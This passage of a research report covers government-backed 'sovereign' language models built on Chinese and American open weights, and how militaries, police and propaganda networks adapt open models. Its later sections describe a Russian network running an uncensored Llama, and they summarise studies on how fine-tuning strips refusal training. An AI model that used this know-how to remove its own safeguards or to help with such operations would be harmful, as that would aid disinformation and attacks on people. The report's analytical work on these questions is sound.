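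Even the revised definition leaves unclear what counts as a component. When the Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the bill, Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026) summarised the sovereign standard as "exclusively Russian components". In September, *«Яндекс» создал суверенную языковую модель Alice AI Foundation* (2026), from the state broadcaster RT, announced Yandex's new model as sovereign and said it had no foreign components. Yandex had trained all the weights, but the model's attention design came from Moonshot in China. If borrowed designs disqualified a model, GigaChat would fail as well, so officials will presumably ignore them. They also seem ready to ignore where the chips come from. The data centres have to be Russian-owned, but their processors are Chinese or Western.

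Russia has not yet registered any model as sovereign or national. Maksut Shadaev, the digital development minister, said on 26 November 2026 that at least two sovereign models and several national ones would be registered in spring 2027 (Профиль, 2026, *Шадаев: весной 2027 года в России зарегистрируют как минимум две суверенные модели ИИ*). He wants these models to have priority in schools, hospitals, government offices and critical infrastructure.

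From 1 March 2027 the government can also decide where only sovereign or national models may be used. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) gives government information systems as the main example. Thotahewage and Tarasenko point out that systems already using a large model on that date can keep it until September 2032, as long as the data stays in Russia. A ministry that installs an unmodified DeepSeek model this winter could therefore run it for more than five years.

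The values test may matter more to users than the rules on origin. The ministry is drafting the procedure with the FSB and the agency responsible for technical security, according to Vedomosti reporting cited by Kuteynikov and Popovets. Developers would disclose their filters, accredited laboratories would question the model and try to get around its safeguards, and the ministry would make the final decision. A presidential decree already lists the values, and officials plan to turn that list into a benchmark. In April a deputy minister, Alexander Shoitov, said that AI should have censorship mechanisms on both questions and answers. A company that adapts Qwen will therefore have to check the model's answers on political topics as well as its command of Russian, because Alibaba trained it with China's government in mind.

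### What Russian businesses actually run

Many business customers still choose foreign models. In the first half of 2026, Yandex's own models processed 54 percent of the tokens on Yandex AI Studio, the company's cloud platform for businesses. Qwen processed 21.2 percent, DeepSeek 13.5 percent and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 7.5 percent, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia*, which draws on the business daily Kommersant.

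Qwen and DeepSeek together make up 34.7 percent, but the share of work done on weights of Chinese origin was probably much higher, because Yandex's flagship during those months was still the Qwen-based Alice AI LLM. If Yandex's customers had used only that model, the share would be 88.7 percent. Yandex also offered models it had trained itself, so the true figure is between 34.7 and 88.7 percent.

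The trend on other Russian clouds is the same. On the MTS platform, customers used Chinese models eleven times as much in the first half of 2026 as in the whole of 2025, with Qwen first, then Z.AI's GLM and Moonshot's Kimi. Market participants told Kommersant that Chinese models were cheaper for similar quality and easier to pay for, since sanctions keep many Western companies from operating in Russia. These figures cover business clouds but not Sber's own services or the consumer version of Alice, where Russian models are presumably used more.

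### Iran and the Gulf

Iran's government presented a prototype of a national AI platform in March 2025. Nearly 100 researchers and other experts worked on it, many from Sharif University of Technology, which is under international sanctions for its military research. According to the officials in charge, quoted in *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype* (2025) by the Persian-language broadcaster Iran International, the platform was open source, used no foreign company's interface, and would keep working if the internet were cut off because it ran on Iran's domestic network. Vice-President Hossein Afshin said sanctions could no longer take the technology away. The government planned a full release by March 2026.

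Nobody at the launch named a base model. "Open source" could mean that the engineers started from published foreign weights, assembled the platform from free software, or intended to publish the result. A platform that runs without foreign interfaces needs a local copy of some model's weights, and downloading one would have been by far the easiest way to get it. Sharif's representative also admitted that Iran was behind its neighbours in AI. A foreign base is therefore likely, but this is an inference from Iran's circumstances. The officials' statements would be equally true of a model trained in Tehran.

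Better information is available for the Gulf. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, keeps a Sovereign AI Index of government-backed projects outside the United States and China. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a post by one of the index's compilers on the blog consensusdrift, covers the results. Where projects have disclosed their base models, the index records them. It lists Saudi Arabia's ALLaM as built on Llama and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think as built on Qwen2.5. The Abu Dhabi company G42 and the university MBZUAI released K2-Think as an open model in September 2025. Oman keeps its model, Moein, closed for internal government use.

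| Model | Starting weights | Where the claim comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Alice AI LLM (Yandex, 2025) | Qwen3-235B | The developer's technical report |
| Alice AI Foundation (Yandex, 2026) | Its own | The developer's technical report |
| T-pro 2.0 (T-Bank) | Qwen3-32B | The developer's paper |
| GigaChat 3 (Sber) | Its own, with a design like DeepSeek V3's | The developer's release notes |
| Cotype (MTS) | Qwen2.5-32B | Outside tests; analysts citing the developer's blog confirm the Qwen family |
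| BerryLM (Wildberries) | A Qwen model | Outside tests only |
| ALLaM (Saudi Arabia) | Llama | The index, from disclosures |
| K2-Think (United Arab Emirates) | Qwen2.5 | The index, from disclosures |
| National platform (Iran) | Not named | Officials at the launch |

### China's start on Llama

When Chinese labs began building on Llama, outsiders had the same trouble telling borrowed designs from borrowed weights. In November 2023 the Beijing start-up 01.AI released Yi-34B, and developers noticed that it used Llama's structure with a couple of parts renamed. The company replied that it had trained the weights from scratch and agreed to restore the original names. DeepSeek's first general language model, released around the same time, also largely followed Llama's design, but DeepSeek trained the weights itself.

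Within about two years, Chinese companies were publishing the models that others copied. A country with plenty of engineers and chips can evidently move past copying designs quickly. Sber and Yandex are attempting something similar with far fewer of both.

### How common this is

Building a national model on existing open weights is common, and democracies do it at least as readily as authoritarian states. The Sovereign AI Index counted 50 government-backed language-model projects as of January 2026. Of the 40 that had disclosed how they were built, 17 were built from scratch, 19 on an existing open-weight model, and 4 both ways. The 23 projects that used an existing model reported 36 base models between them, because some used several.

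Llama accounted for 14 of the 36 projects, including ones in Saudi Arabia, Taiwan, Greece, Chile and Indonesia. Models from the French company Mistral accounted for 7, including projects in Poland, Denmark and Bulgaria, and Google's Gemma for 6. Qwen accounted for only 5. The other main model was Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, with 3.

Qwen's share is small but growing. Before 2025, Singapore's was the only project in the index that used it. Four more followed in 2025, one per quarter: two in Thailand, one in Uganda, and K2-Think. The index leaves out the Russian models, presumably because companies built them and they don't meet its definition of a government project. Counting Yandex, T-Bank and MTS once each would raise Qwen's total to 8, ahead of Mistral's. The index therefore probably understates how much authoritarian states in particular rely on Chinese weights, because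 it omits the Russian cases, which are among the most thoroughly documented anywhere.

### Independence, or a new supplier?

The Russia Program argues that Russia has only exchanged dependence on the United States for dependence on China. Some precedent supports this. Russia's register of domestic software, which opened in 2016, accepted products containing open-source code from any country, and the new "national" status treats foreign weights in much the same way. In a 2024 survey by K2 Cyber Security, 30 percent of firms said that replacing Western imports had in practice meant buying Chinese software.

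But a downloaded model leaves its users less dependent on the supplier than most software does. When Microsoft, Oracle and SAP suspended deliveries and support in 2022, their Russian customers could no longer properly maintain the systems they had. Alibaba has no comparable power over the copy of Qwen3 in a Yandex data centre. If Alibaba stopped publishing new models, T-Bank would be the worst affected. Sber and Yandex could keep training their own, but without Chinese papers and models to learn from, they would probably fall further behind.

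Russia's dependence on foreign chips is harder to escape. Its own AI processors are not due until around 2029 or 2030, and Chinese factories have been unwilling to make Russian-designed processors because they fear American sanctions. In May 2026 Sber said it was looking for Chinese chips to run GigaChat, the Atlantic Council reports. But Chinese suppliers serve domestic customers first, and bne IntelliNews says Russian buyers can wait for years. GigaChat, the one Russian flagship model that never used Chinese weights, may therefore come to run on Chinese chips. Beijing would then have more influence over it through chip deliveries than Alibaba has over T-pro.

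The Gulf states depend on more than one foreign supplier. The United Arab Emirates released its model based on China's Qwen a few months after the announcement of Stargate UAE, an American-backed data-centre project, so it was relying on both China and the United States. American suppliers can also become unreliable, as Saudi Arabia's position shows. Meta's AI chief has said that the company's newer Muse Spark model is not suitable for open release in its current form, and if Meta keeps withholding its new models, the builders of ALLaM will need a different base for future versions. Iran's weak point is again hardware. A European Union report cited by Iran International found that the country imports its AI hardware mainly through the Emirates, with some from China, Turkey and India.

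Russia now wants to supply AI to other countries. In June 2026 Sber's first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, told Reuters that the bank was offering its technology to countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania that can't afford to build their own. He admitted that the first systems might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign ones. The Atlantic Council asks whether these customers would receive a copy of the model or only access to a service in Russia. A government that only had access to the service would depend on Moscow far more than Yandex depended on Alibaba, because Sber could read its requests and cut it off. A government with enough chips to run GigaChat 3 could avoid this by downloading the model's weights, which Sber has published under the MIT licence.

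## How have armies, police and propaganda networks used modified open models?

Companies such as T-Tech describe their models in public to attract customers and engineers. Armies, police and propaganda networks mostly don't, so outsiders rely on academic papers, tenders, mistakes on websites, and the logs of AI companies whose products these groups also used. The resulting findings range from nearly certain to educated guesses.

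### ChatBIT

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a chatbot that answers questions on military subjects, in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024). Two of the researchers worked for the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and four for universities. They built ChatBIT by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA-13B on about 100,000 dialogue records that they had collected online. They wanted a model for open-source intelligence, which is intelligence drawn from public material such as news sites.

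ChatBIT's developers tested it against Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that American academics had also made from Llama. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. Both measures count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer, usually on a scale of 0 to 100. The gains are modest, and the test is weak because a model trained on 100,000 military dialogues will tend to use the expected wording even when its facts are no better.

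The paper drew wide attention that November, when Pomfret and Pang (2024) covered it for Reuters in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* and Cheung (2024) analysed it for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*. Some accounts have since wrongly credited ChatBIT with roughly 90 percent of GPT-4's performance, though the paper's abstract doesn't mention GPT-4. Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT had beaten other models that were about 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, and Cheung attributes the figure to Vicuna. Even for Vicuna it is slightly wrong, because Vicuna's developers had claimed 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4.

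ChatBIT's base was almost certainly the original LLaMA-13B, although both articles call it Llama 2. Pomfret and Pang date the model to February 2023, when Meta released the first version, and Llama 2 came out that July. Cheung cites the paper that introduced the first version and gives its training text as one trillion tokens, half of what Meta used for Llama 2. ChatBIT is the best-known military derivative of an "open" model, but Meta had offered the original LLaMA weights only to researchers who applied for them. Someone leaked them within about a week.

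Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorised and broke the company's acceptable use policy. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens that go into most models. Her comparison confuses pretraining with fine-tuning. LLaMA had already been trained on a trillion tokens, and 100,000 dialogues is a reasonable amount for fine-tuning. But she also wondered what the team had really achieved, which is a fair question given the test results.

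No public evidence shows that any military unit has used ChatBIT. The researchers didn't say whether it had entered service, and they listed strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions as future uses to explore. Their listed funder was Beijing's natural science foundation, which suggests an academic project more than a military order. Cheung concludes that adapted Llama models are improving China's defence capabilities, but the evidence he presents doesn't establish this.

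The other Llama papers he found also describe experiments. Researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, while a second, faster program adjusted tactics from moment to moment. In one simulation, this raised the program's score by 25 to 31 percent. An institute under the arms manufacturer Norinco explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises, and police in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province, studied language models for summarising incidents and sorting reports. These papers show that Chinese military and police researchers could get Llama and knew how to adapt it, but not what software officers used on duty.

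### DeepSeek and Qwen in Chinese military records

Chinese military researchers were already using domestic models alongside Llama. In October 2024, a Norinco institute applied to patent a military intelligence model fine-tuned from ChatGLM, a Chinese open model. That December, the Academy of Military Science applied to patent a system that writes Chinese news briefs from English websites. The academy's application mentioned Llama and three Chinese models, and one of the inventors, Geng Guotong, also co-wrote the ChatBIT paper.

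After DeepSeek released V3 and R1 in the winter of 2024–25, buyers soon began asking for DeepSeek by name. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the American security company Recorded Future, found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in procurement records of the PLA and the defence industry by late May 2025, the earliest from February. DeepSeek appeared far more often than Qwen or ChatGLM. Reuters later counted only about a dozen tenders from PLA-affiliated organisations in 2025, according to Taiwan News. The counts differ partly because Haver included defence companies and counted repeated references to the same document. Neither count shows how many of the systems were delivered.

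Haver judges it very likely that the PLA adopted DeepSeek rapidly in early 2025, but the procurement documents don't show whether it used the models for intelligence. Her evidence of intelligence use comes from a contractor, TRS, which says it has supplied an intelligence model built on DeepSeek to several defence departments and two military universities. TRS may be exaggerating to sell its products. Among hundreds of likely references to generative AI, Haver found three probable purchases for intelligence work and fifteen more that were plausible but unconfirmed. One of the three probable purchases was a system to detect early signs of infectious disease.

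Some of the procurement requests are closer to combat. One was for a DeepSeek-based command system for groups of unmanned vehicles, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Officials also promoted Norinco's P60 military vehicle as an early showcase for DeepSeek, though how far the army has deployed such systems is a state secret, according to OODAloop, a security news site. Cheung and Lau (2025) report in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* that some powerful Chinese military institutions back DeepSeek, while others remain sceptical of its usefulness.

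The newest records appear in a joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published in November. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), they include:

- a notice from October 2024 asking for Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network, where staff could adapt them for local use;
- a request from January 2026 for servers that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system;
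- a notice from July 2026 specifying DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network where personnel practise attacks, and asking for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

The committees identified no live operation in which the military used DeepSeek. They reported that people associated with a military cyber-intelligence unit had visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, known abroad as Z.AI, several times. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what was discussed. The Republican chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and critical infrastructure, so they had a reason to look for alarming material. The limits they put on their findings therefore make the report more credible on this point.

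The People's Liberation Army (PLA) also explored DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax on isolated internal networks for writing software and running AI agents, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). Having the weights matters most on such networks, because they have no outside connection to a hosted model. But the PLA could probably have ordered a private copy from a Chinese company, so its use of published weights doesn't prove that it needed them to be public.

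The tenders also don't show whether the companies helped, since anyone can download the weights. A State Department spokesperson told Reuters in October 2025 that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, the Taipei Times (2025) reports. DeepSeek didn't respond to Reuters' questions, and Alibaba declined to comment on military use of Qwen, according to DroneXL (2025).

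Chinese military researchers have also trained domestic systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's hosted models, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). A military model that runs on Chinese weights may therefore owe some of its capabilities to an American model.

### CopyCop

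The clearest case of a propaganda network running its own modified model is CopyCop, a Russian network that other researchers call Storm-1516. It operates websites that pose as local newspapers, political parties and fact-checkers. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) attributes more than 300 sites to the network in that year, including 94 aimed at Germany's February election. Recorded Future judges that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs them with support from a Moscow think tank and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

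Most of the sites carry ordinary news rewritten by a language model, which makes them look like working newspapers. The operators then use some of them to publish invented stories, often with a faked video of a supposed whistleblower. Of 35 sites aimed at American readers, only six had carried original CopyCop stories or appeared on social media by the time of the report. The rest were adding rewritten news.

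Recorded Future had several kinds of evidence that Dougan's network had moved from commercial AI services to its own copy of Llama:

- In February 2025 one of the fake American sites published a stray message from the model itself. It offered to rewrite the supplied text and gave its "knowledge cutoff", the date at which its training text ended, as January 2023.
- In March 2025 a web address with ties to Dougan showed the login page of Open WebUI, a program for chatting with models on one's own server.
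- During an interview with French television, Dougan showed a script on screen that called Ollama, which runs models locally.
- At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan talked about an "uncensored" version of Llama. He had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune Western models on the Russian government's view of events.

The network very likely runs an uncensored version of Llama on its own machines. Dougan said so himself, and the login page and the script support his account.

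The evidence for which exact model was used is much weaker. The analysts name two candidates, dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b and Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored, both versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama that volunteers had retrained to refuse less. They looked for a Llama with a knowledge cutoff near January 2023, then picked the two most popular uncensored versions. A model's output about its own cutoff is often wrong, and popularity is only a rough guide to which model one man in Moscow downloaded. The report also describes both candidates inconsistently, as versions of Llama 3.1 in one passage and of Llama 3 elsewhere. Their names suggest Llama 3, as does the cutoff date, because Meta lists March 2023 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and December 2023 for Llama 3.1. The analysts' word "likely" seems about right for the claim that he used one of the two, but would be too strong for either one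 alone.

Recorded Future's claim about GRU money comes from the US Treasury and the Washington Post, which both linked Dougan's servers to GRU funding in 2024. The claim is plausible, and the sums needn't have been large, since a model with 8 billion parameters fits on a good gaming graphics card.

Dougan said at the round table that he wanted his own model because there were no good ones for amplifying Russian news, as the Western ones had a Western bias. Removing refusals only partly solves that problem, since a model that never refuses still reflects the assumptions in its original training text. Fine-tuning on TASS articles might change those assumptions. Dougan asked for the articles, but that doesn't show he trained a model on them, and Recorded Future doesn't report a finished pro-Russian model.

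Using a small, uncensored model also seems to have led the network to publish more mistakes. Its scripts needed the rewritten articles in a fixed data format, but the model sometimes returned a request for clarification instead, which then appeared on the site as news. Recorded Future suggests that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions. A larger hosted model would probably have made fewer such mistakes, but its provider might have closed the account. The network mostly rewrites news and evidently found this trade-off acceptable. Its stories still reached real audiences, mainly because pro-Russian influencers spread them.

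### A Chinese police user's reports

OpenAI learned about local models in China from a user who kept returning to ChatGPT. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes how OpenAI banned the user's account, which was linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused to help with the draft plan, which included negative comments about her, complaints from fake foreign residents, and anger about American tariffs.

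At the end of the month the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report listed a hashtag that called Takaichi a "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators found it on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, alongside cartoons with the themes in the plan. Many of the accounts dated from late October, so the campaign almost certainly went ahead without ChatGPT's help. It reached hardly anyone, as the most popular cartoon on Pixiv had 108 views and the YouTube videos had fewer than ten each.

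The investigators could not tell which model, if any, had replaced ChatGPT, and people could have written the comments themselves. One Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, and they don't seem to have come from OpenAI's models, so the operators probably used another image generator.

According to one of the monthly reports that the user asked ChatGPT to edit, police teams in the user's province had experimented with three local models: the Chinese language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and YOLOv8, a Western program that recognises objects in images. The user said the wider effort, which the police called "cyber special operations", used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing and paperwork, mostly with open-weight models on local machines. OpenAI couldn't confirm this.

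The user's reports deserve some trust because the investigators checked other parts of them. The user described a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America had reported such a hoax in 2023. The user also described a website with dissidents' personal details, and its unusual Chinese name matched the logo of a site that OpenAI had exposed in 2024. But an official writing to superiors has reason to make a programme look modern, and the three models named in a monthly report could have been part of a working system or only tried briefly.

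The operations depended far more on people than on any model. The user counted 300 operators in one province and mentioned similar teams in others. Their methods included filing thousands of false complaints against a dissident's account and posing as American immigration officials. By the user's figures, one unit made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them drew more than 300 shares or comments.

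A year earlier, in February 2025, OpenAI had reported that users in China asked ChatGPT to help debug code and write sales material for a tool that searched X, Facebook and other platforms for posts about protests and Chinese politics. The users said that the tool's reports went to the Chinese authorities. The tool did not seem to run on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's investigators thought it used a version of Meta's open-weight Llama model. They had seen the code and sales material but not the tool in operation, so neither the choice of model nor the customers are certain.

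### Iranian operators and hosted models

Public evidence shows Iran's operators mostly using American hosted AI services. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) collects evidence from January to June 2026, when Iran crushed mass protests and then fought the United States and Israel. Google found that the hacking group APT42 used Google's Gemini model to write and debug malicious tools. The group also gave Gemini a target's biography and asked it to create a persona the target would trust. Another group, probably tied to Iran's intelligence ministry, reportedly used ChatGPT to refine a script for deleting databases in an attack on Vyncs, an American vehicle-tracking service. A propaganda network called Storm-2035 had earlier used ChatGPT to write in several languages and voices.

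The analysts conclude that AI very likely sped up Iranian operators' existing work rather than giving them new abilities. The hackers still relied on the deceptive emails, stolen passwords and disk-wiping software they had used for years. HarfangLab, a French security company, studied a campaign, built quickly with AI tools, that targeted Iranian activists, and judged that AI had not made up for a lack of deep technical understanding. Before the war, Iran's commanders had boasted of AI in their drones and missiles, but no one has publicly confirmed its use in the strikes.

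AI made the most difference to propaganda. Explosive Media, a group whose customers include the Iranian government, could make a two-minute animated video in about a day. Another campaign drew more than 40 million views with fake scenes of American military funerals and grieving families, apparently made with only two or three basic prompts. Without AI, such videos would have needed a studio and far more time.

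But being able to generate posts easily doesn't mean many people will see them. One Russian-linked user asked ChatGPT for seven posts in a single prompt, and OpenAI traced six of them to different accounts on X. The most viewed post, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while the least viewed, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. Since the same model wrote all the posts from one prompt, the gap must come mostly from who posted them. A better or less restricted model would not have helped the smaller account much.

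That suggests propagandists lose little by using a weak local model, but also gain little from one unless a hosted service keeps refusing them. Refusals are patchy. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese operators who used ChatGPT for comments and cartoons about electricity prices and data centres. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a dissident but produced much of the other material they requested. The operators had to use VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI doesn't serve China. OpenAI couldn't explain why they went to that trouble when Chinese policy favoured local models, but they may have wanted better English.

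### Why hosted misuse is easier to find

When someone misuses ChatGPT, OpenAI's investigators can read back through months of conversation, compare the text with posts on social media, and publish what they find. Meta can't do this for a copy of Llama in Moscow, so the local cases came to light in other ways:

| Case | Where the model ran | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT | Locally | The developers' own paper |
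| DeepSeek in the PLA | Locally, where the records say | Procurement notices and a contractor's claims |
| CopyCop | On Dougan's servers | Stray model messages, a visible script and Dougan's remarks |
| Chinese police teams | Locally, by the user's account | Reports that the user pasted into ChatGPT |
| APT42 | On Google's servers | Google's monitoring of Gemini |

If the police officer had used Qwen to edit the monthly reports, OpenAI would have had no record of the operation. Dougan could have stayed quiet and filtered out the model's stray messages. People who run models locally and avoid such mistakes don't appear in the table.

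Nobody knows what share of operations on hosted or local models is detected, so the number of published cases can't be used to determine which kind propagandists or hackers prefer. Suppose there were 100 operations on hosted models and 100 on local ones, and outsiders discovered 40 of the hosted operations and 4 of the local ones. Hosted misuse would then appear ten times as common in the public record, although the two were equally common.

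Some of the evidence on Iran is ambiguous in the same way. Group-IB, another security company, found emojis in the working notes of a piece of Iranian malware and took them as a sign that an AI model had written part of the code. But the emojis don't identify the model, and a copy of Qwen running in Tehran would have left the same ones. The Recorded Future report repeatedly names Gemini and ChatGPT because Google and OpenAI investigate their own users. Iran's internet blackouts also hid much of what happened inside the country during the protests and the war.

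Hosted services outside the United States are another gap in the evidence. When a propagandist uses DeepSeek's own chatbot, the logs are stored on DeepSeek's servers, where OpenAI's investigators can't read them.

Procurement records have the opposite bias, because armies mostly write tenders for things they will install on their own networks. The wording of a tender can also be ambiguous. In August 2024 a Chinese naval research institute asked for a tool with an "OpenAI interface". Haver took this as a sign that the institute probably wanted OpenAI's technology. She may be right, but the institute could also have meant a model on its own servers, because many programs that run open models locally accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's service, and engineers often call this an OpenAI interface too.

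This bias affects the finding that AI mostly sped up old methods less than it affects the counts of who used which model, because victims and security companies can examine an attack or a fake news site even if they don't know what produced it. If local models had given Iranian hackers a new kind of weapon, investigators should have seen its effects in the attacks they examined. However, that evidence would not include a spying operation that nobody noticed.

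## What safeguards does a released model carry, and why does fine-tuning remove them?

The kind of retraining that produced Dougan's uncensored Llama removes some safeguards but not others, depending on whether they are outside the model, in its behaviour or in its knowledge.

### Where safeguards sit

Safeguards around a model, such as filters, monitoring and account bans, stay with the provider when someone downloads the weights. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes (UK AISI / CAISI (2026)) compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with closed American models on cyberattack tasks. They switched off the American models' outer safeguards to reduce refusals and see everything the models could do. Public users of those models get the safeguards, but anyone who downloads an open model starts without them.

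The same weights can therefore have different safeguards depending on who runs them. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service with its filter on, and on another company's servers with the official weights and no filter. The comparison can't isolate the filter's effect, because the unfiltered test also turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning. A government that runs a downloaded model can add its own outer safeguards and decide what they block. The filters on questions and answers that a Russian deputy minister called for in April would work this way.

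Refusal training changes the weights, so anyone who downloads a model receives that training, along with everything needed to change it. Some models have little refusal training to begin with. UK AISI / CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to write exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or carry out offensive operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The institutes published these findings a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. A military unit that wanted K3 for such work would apparently have had few refusals to remove.

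A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the pretraining text so that the model never learns it. This safeguard carries over to downloaded copies. Retraining the model to stop refusing doesn't supply the missing knowledge, so the new owner would have to find the material and train the model on it.

### Ability and willingness

Refusal training mainly affects how likely a model is to help when asked, which researchers loosely call willingness. It has less effect on ability, meaning what the model can produce when it does help. A model that learned chemistry from textbooks in pretraining still has most of that chemistry in its weights after it learns to decline questions about nerve agents.

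*Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024) gives good reason to think that a model's ability to answer harmful requests is separate from its tendency to refuse them. After fine-tuning, the models in the study answered kinds of harmful request that did not appear in the training examples. The examples couldn't have taught those answers, so the models must already have been able to produce them.

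Removing refusals therefore doesn't add to a model's knowledge. A small model that answers virology questions poorly will still do so afterwards, and may give confident wrong answers where it used to decline. A state that wants a more capable model has to train it further or find a better one.

### What the tests measure

Tests of fine-tuned models need two quantities. One is how often the model complies with harmful requests:

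compliance rate = harmful requests that the model fulfils ÷ harmful requests that testers send

The other is how much general ability the model keeps, usually measured by comparing its scores on an ordinary exam before and after fine-tuning. A common choice is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects.

Measuring only compliance can mislead, because careless training can damage a model so badly that it stops refusing and stops being useful. In *TamperBench*, when Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) looked only for the most harmful replies, one version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59 to 18 percent on a harder version of MMLU. Their main results therefore include only models whose score on that test fell by no more than a tenth. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, also taking into account how specific and convincing a reply was. A convincing reply can still be wrong,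 so even this score doesn't show that the model could help anyone build a weapon.

Safety scores also depend on the test settings, including how much randomness the model uses in choosing words. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned checkpoints and found that changing these settings often shifted the scores substantially. A change of a few points therefore means little, and rates from different studies are hard to compare.

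### The 2023 finding

In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. They tested models with 330 requests, 30 for each of eleven kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the researchers calculated the share that scored 5.

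The researchers tested the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo. They trained each model for one pass through public collections of ordinary instructions meant only to make it more useful. They used the officially recommended training settings for Llama 2 and OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

After fine-tuning on one dataset, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies rated most harmful rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent. With a second dataset, it rose from 4.5 to 23.9 percent. Llama 2's share rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent with the first dataset and from 0.6 to 12.1 percent with the second. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on a third dataset, to teach it to discuss images, raised the share from zero to 18.8 percent.

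Both models still gave the most harmful kind of reply to fewer than half of the requests. Refusals weakened most for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, and political campaigning is close to what a propaganda network wants from a model.

### What later tests found

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Qi's collection of harmful requests to test two models from 2024. They trained copies of the models only on harmless examples, adjusting all the weights in some copies and using LoRA, which trains only a small correction, for others.

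| Model and training | Harmful compliance, before → after | MMLU score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights, 100 examples | 6.2% → 75.4% | 68.6 → 55.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA, 100 examples | 6.2% → 2.4% | 68.6 → 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA, 5,000 examples | 6.2% → 44.8% | 68.6 → 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all weights, 100 examples | 7.3% → 63.6% | 74.3 → 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA, 100 examples | 7.3% → 4.5% | 74.3 → 74.2 |
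| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA, 5,000 examples | 7.3% → 9.1% | 74.3 → 71.7 |

The 75 percent is striking, but Llama also lost almost 14 points on the exam, more than a careful developer would accept. After training on 5,000 examples with all weights adjusted, it scored 28 percent, close to the roughly 25 percent expected from guessing, so that training evidently damaged the whole model. The LoRA rows look more like competent practice, and the refusals in them held up well at first. With more examples, Llama lost many of its refusals, while Qwen lost very few.

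More refusal training before fine-tuning gave only limited protection. Guo and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen on about 10,000 additional refusals, which brought compliance with harmful requests down to zero. Adjusting all the weights on 100 harmless examples then raised it to 59.6 percent in Llama and 67.5 percent in Qwen.

Not every study finds that fine-tuning weakens safeguards. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) compared several light fine-tuning methods and found that safety could fall, stay the same or improve, depending on the method and the base model. LoRA tended to improve it. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards without anyone intending it, but it doesn't always, and a developer can't tell in advance whether it will.

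Newer models still have this problem. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, including several sizes of Qwen3 from 2025, and found that fine-tuning on harmless data still made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, with little loss of ability.

### Why refusals give way so easily

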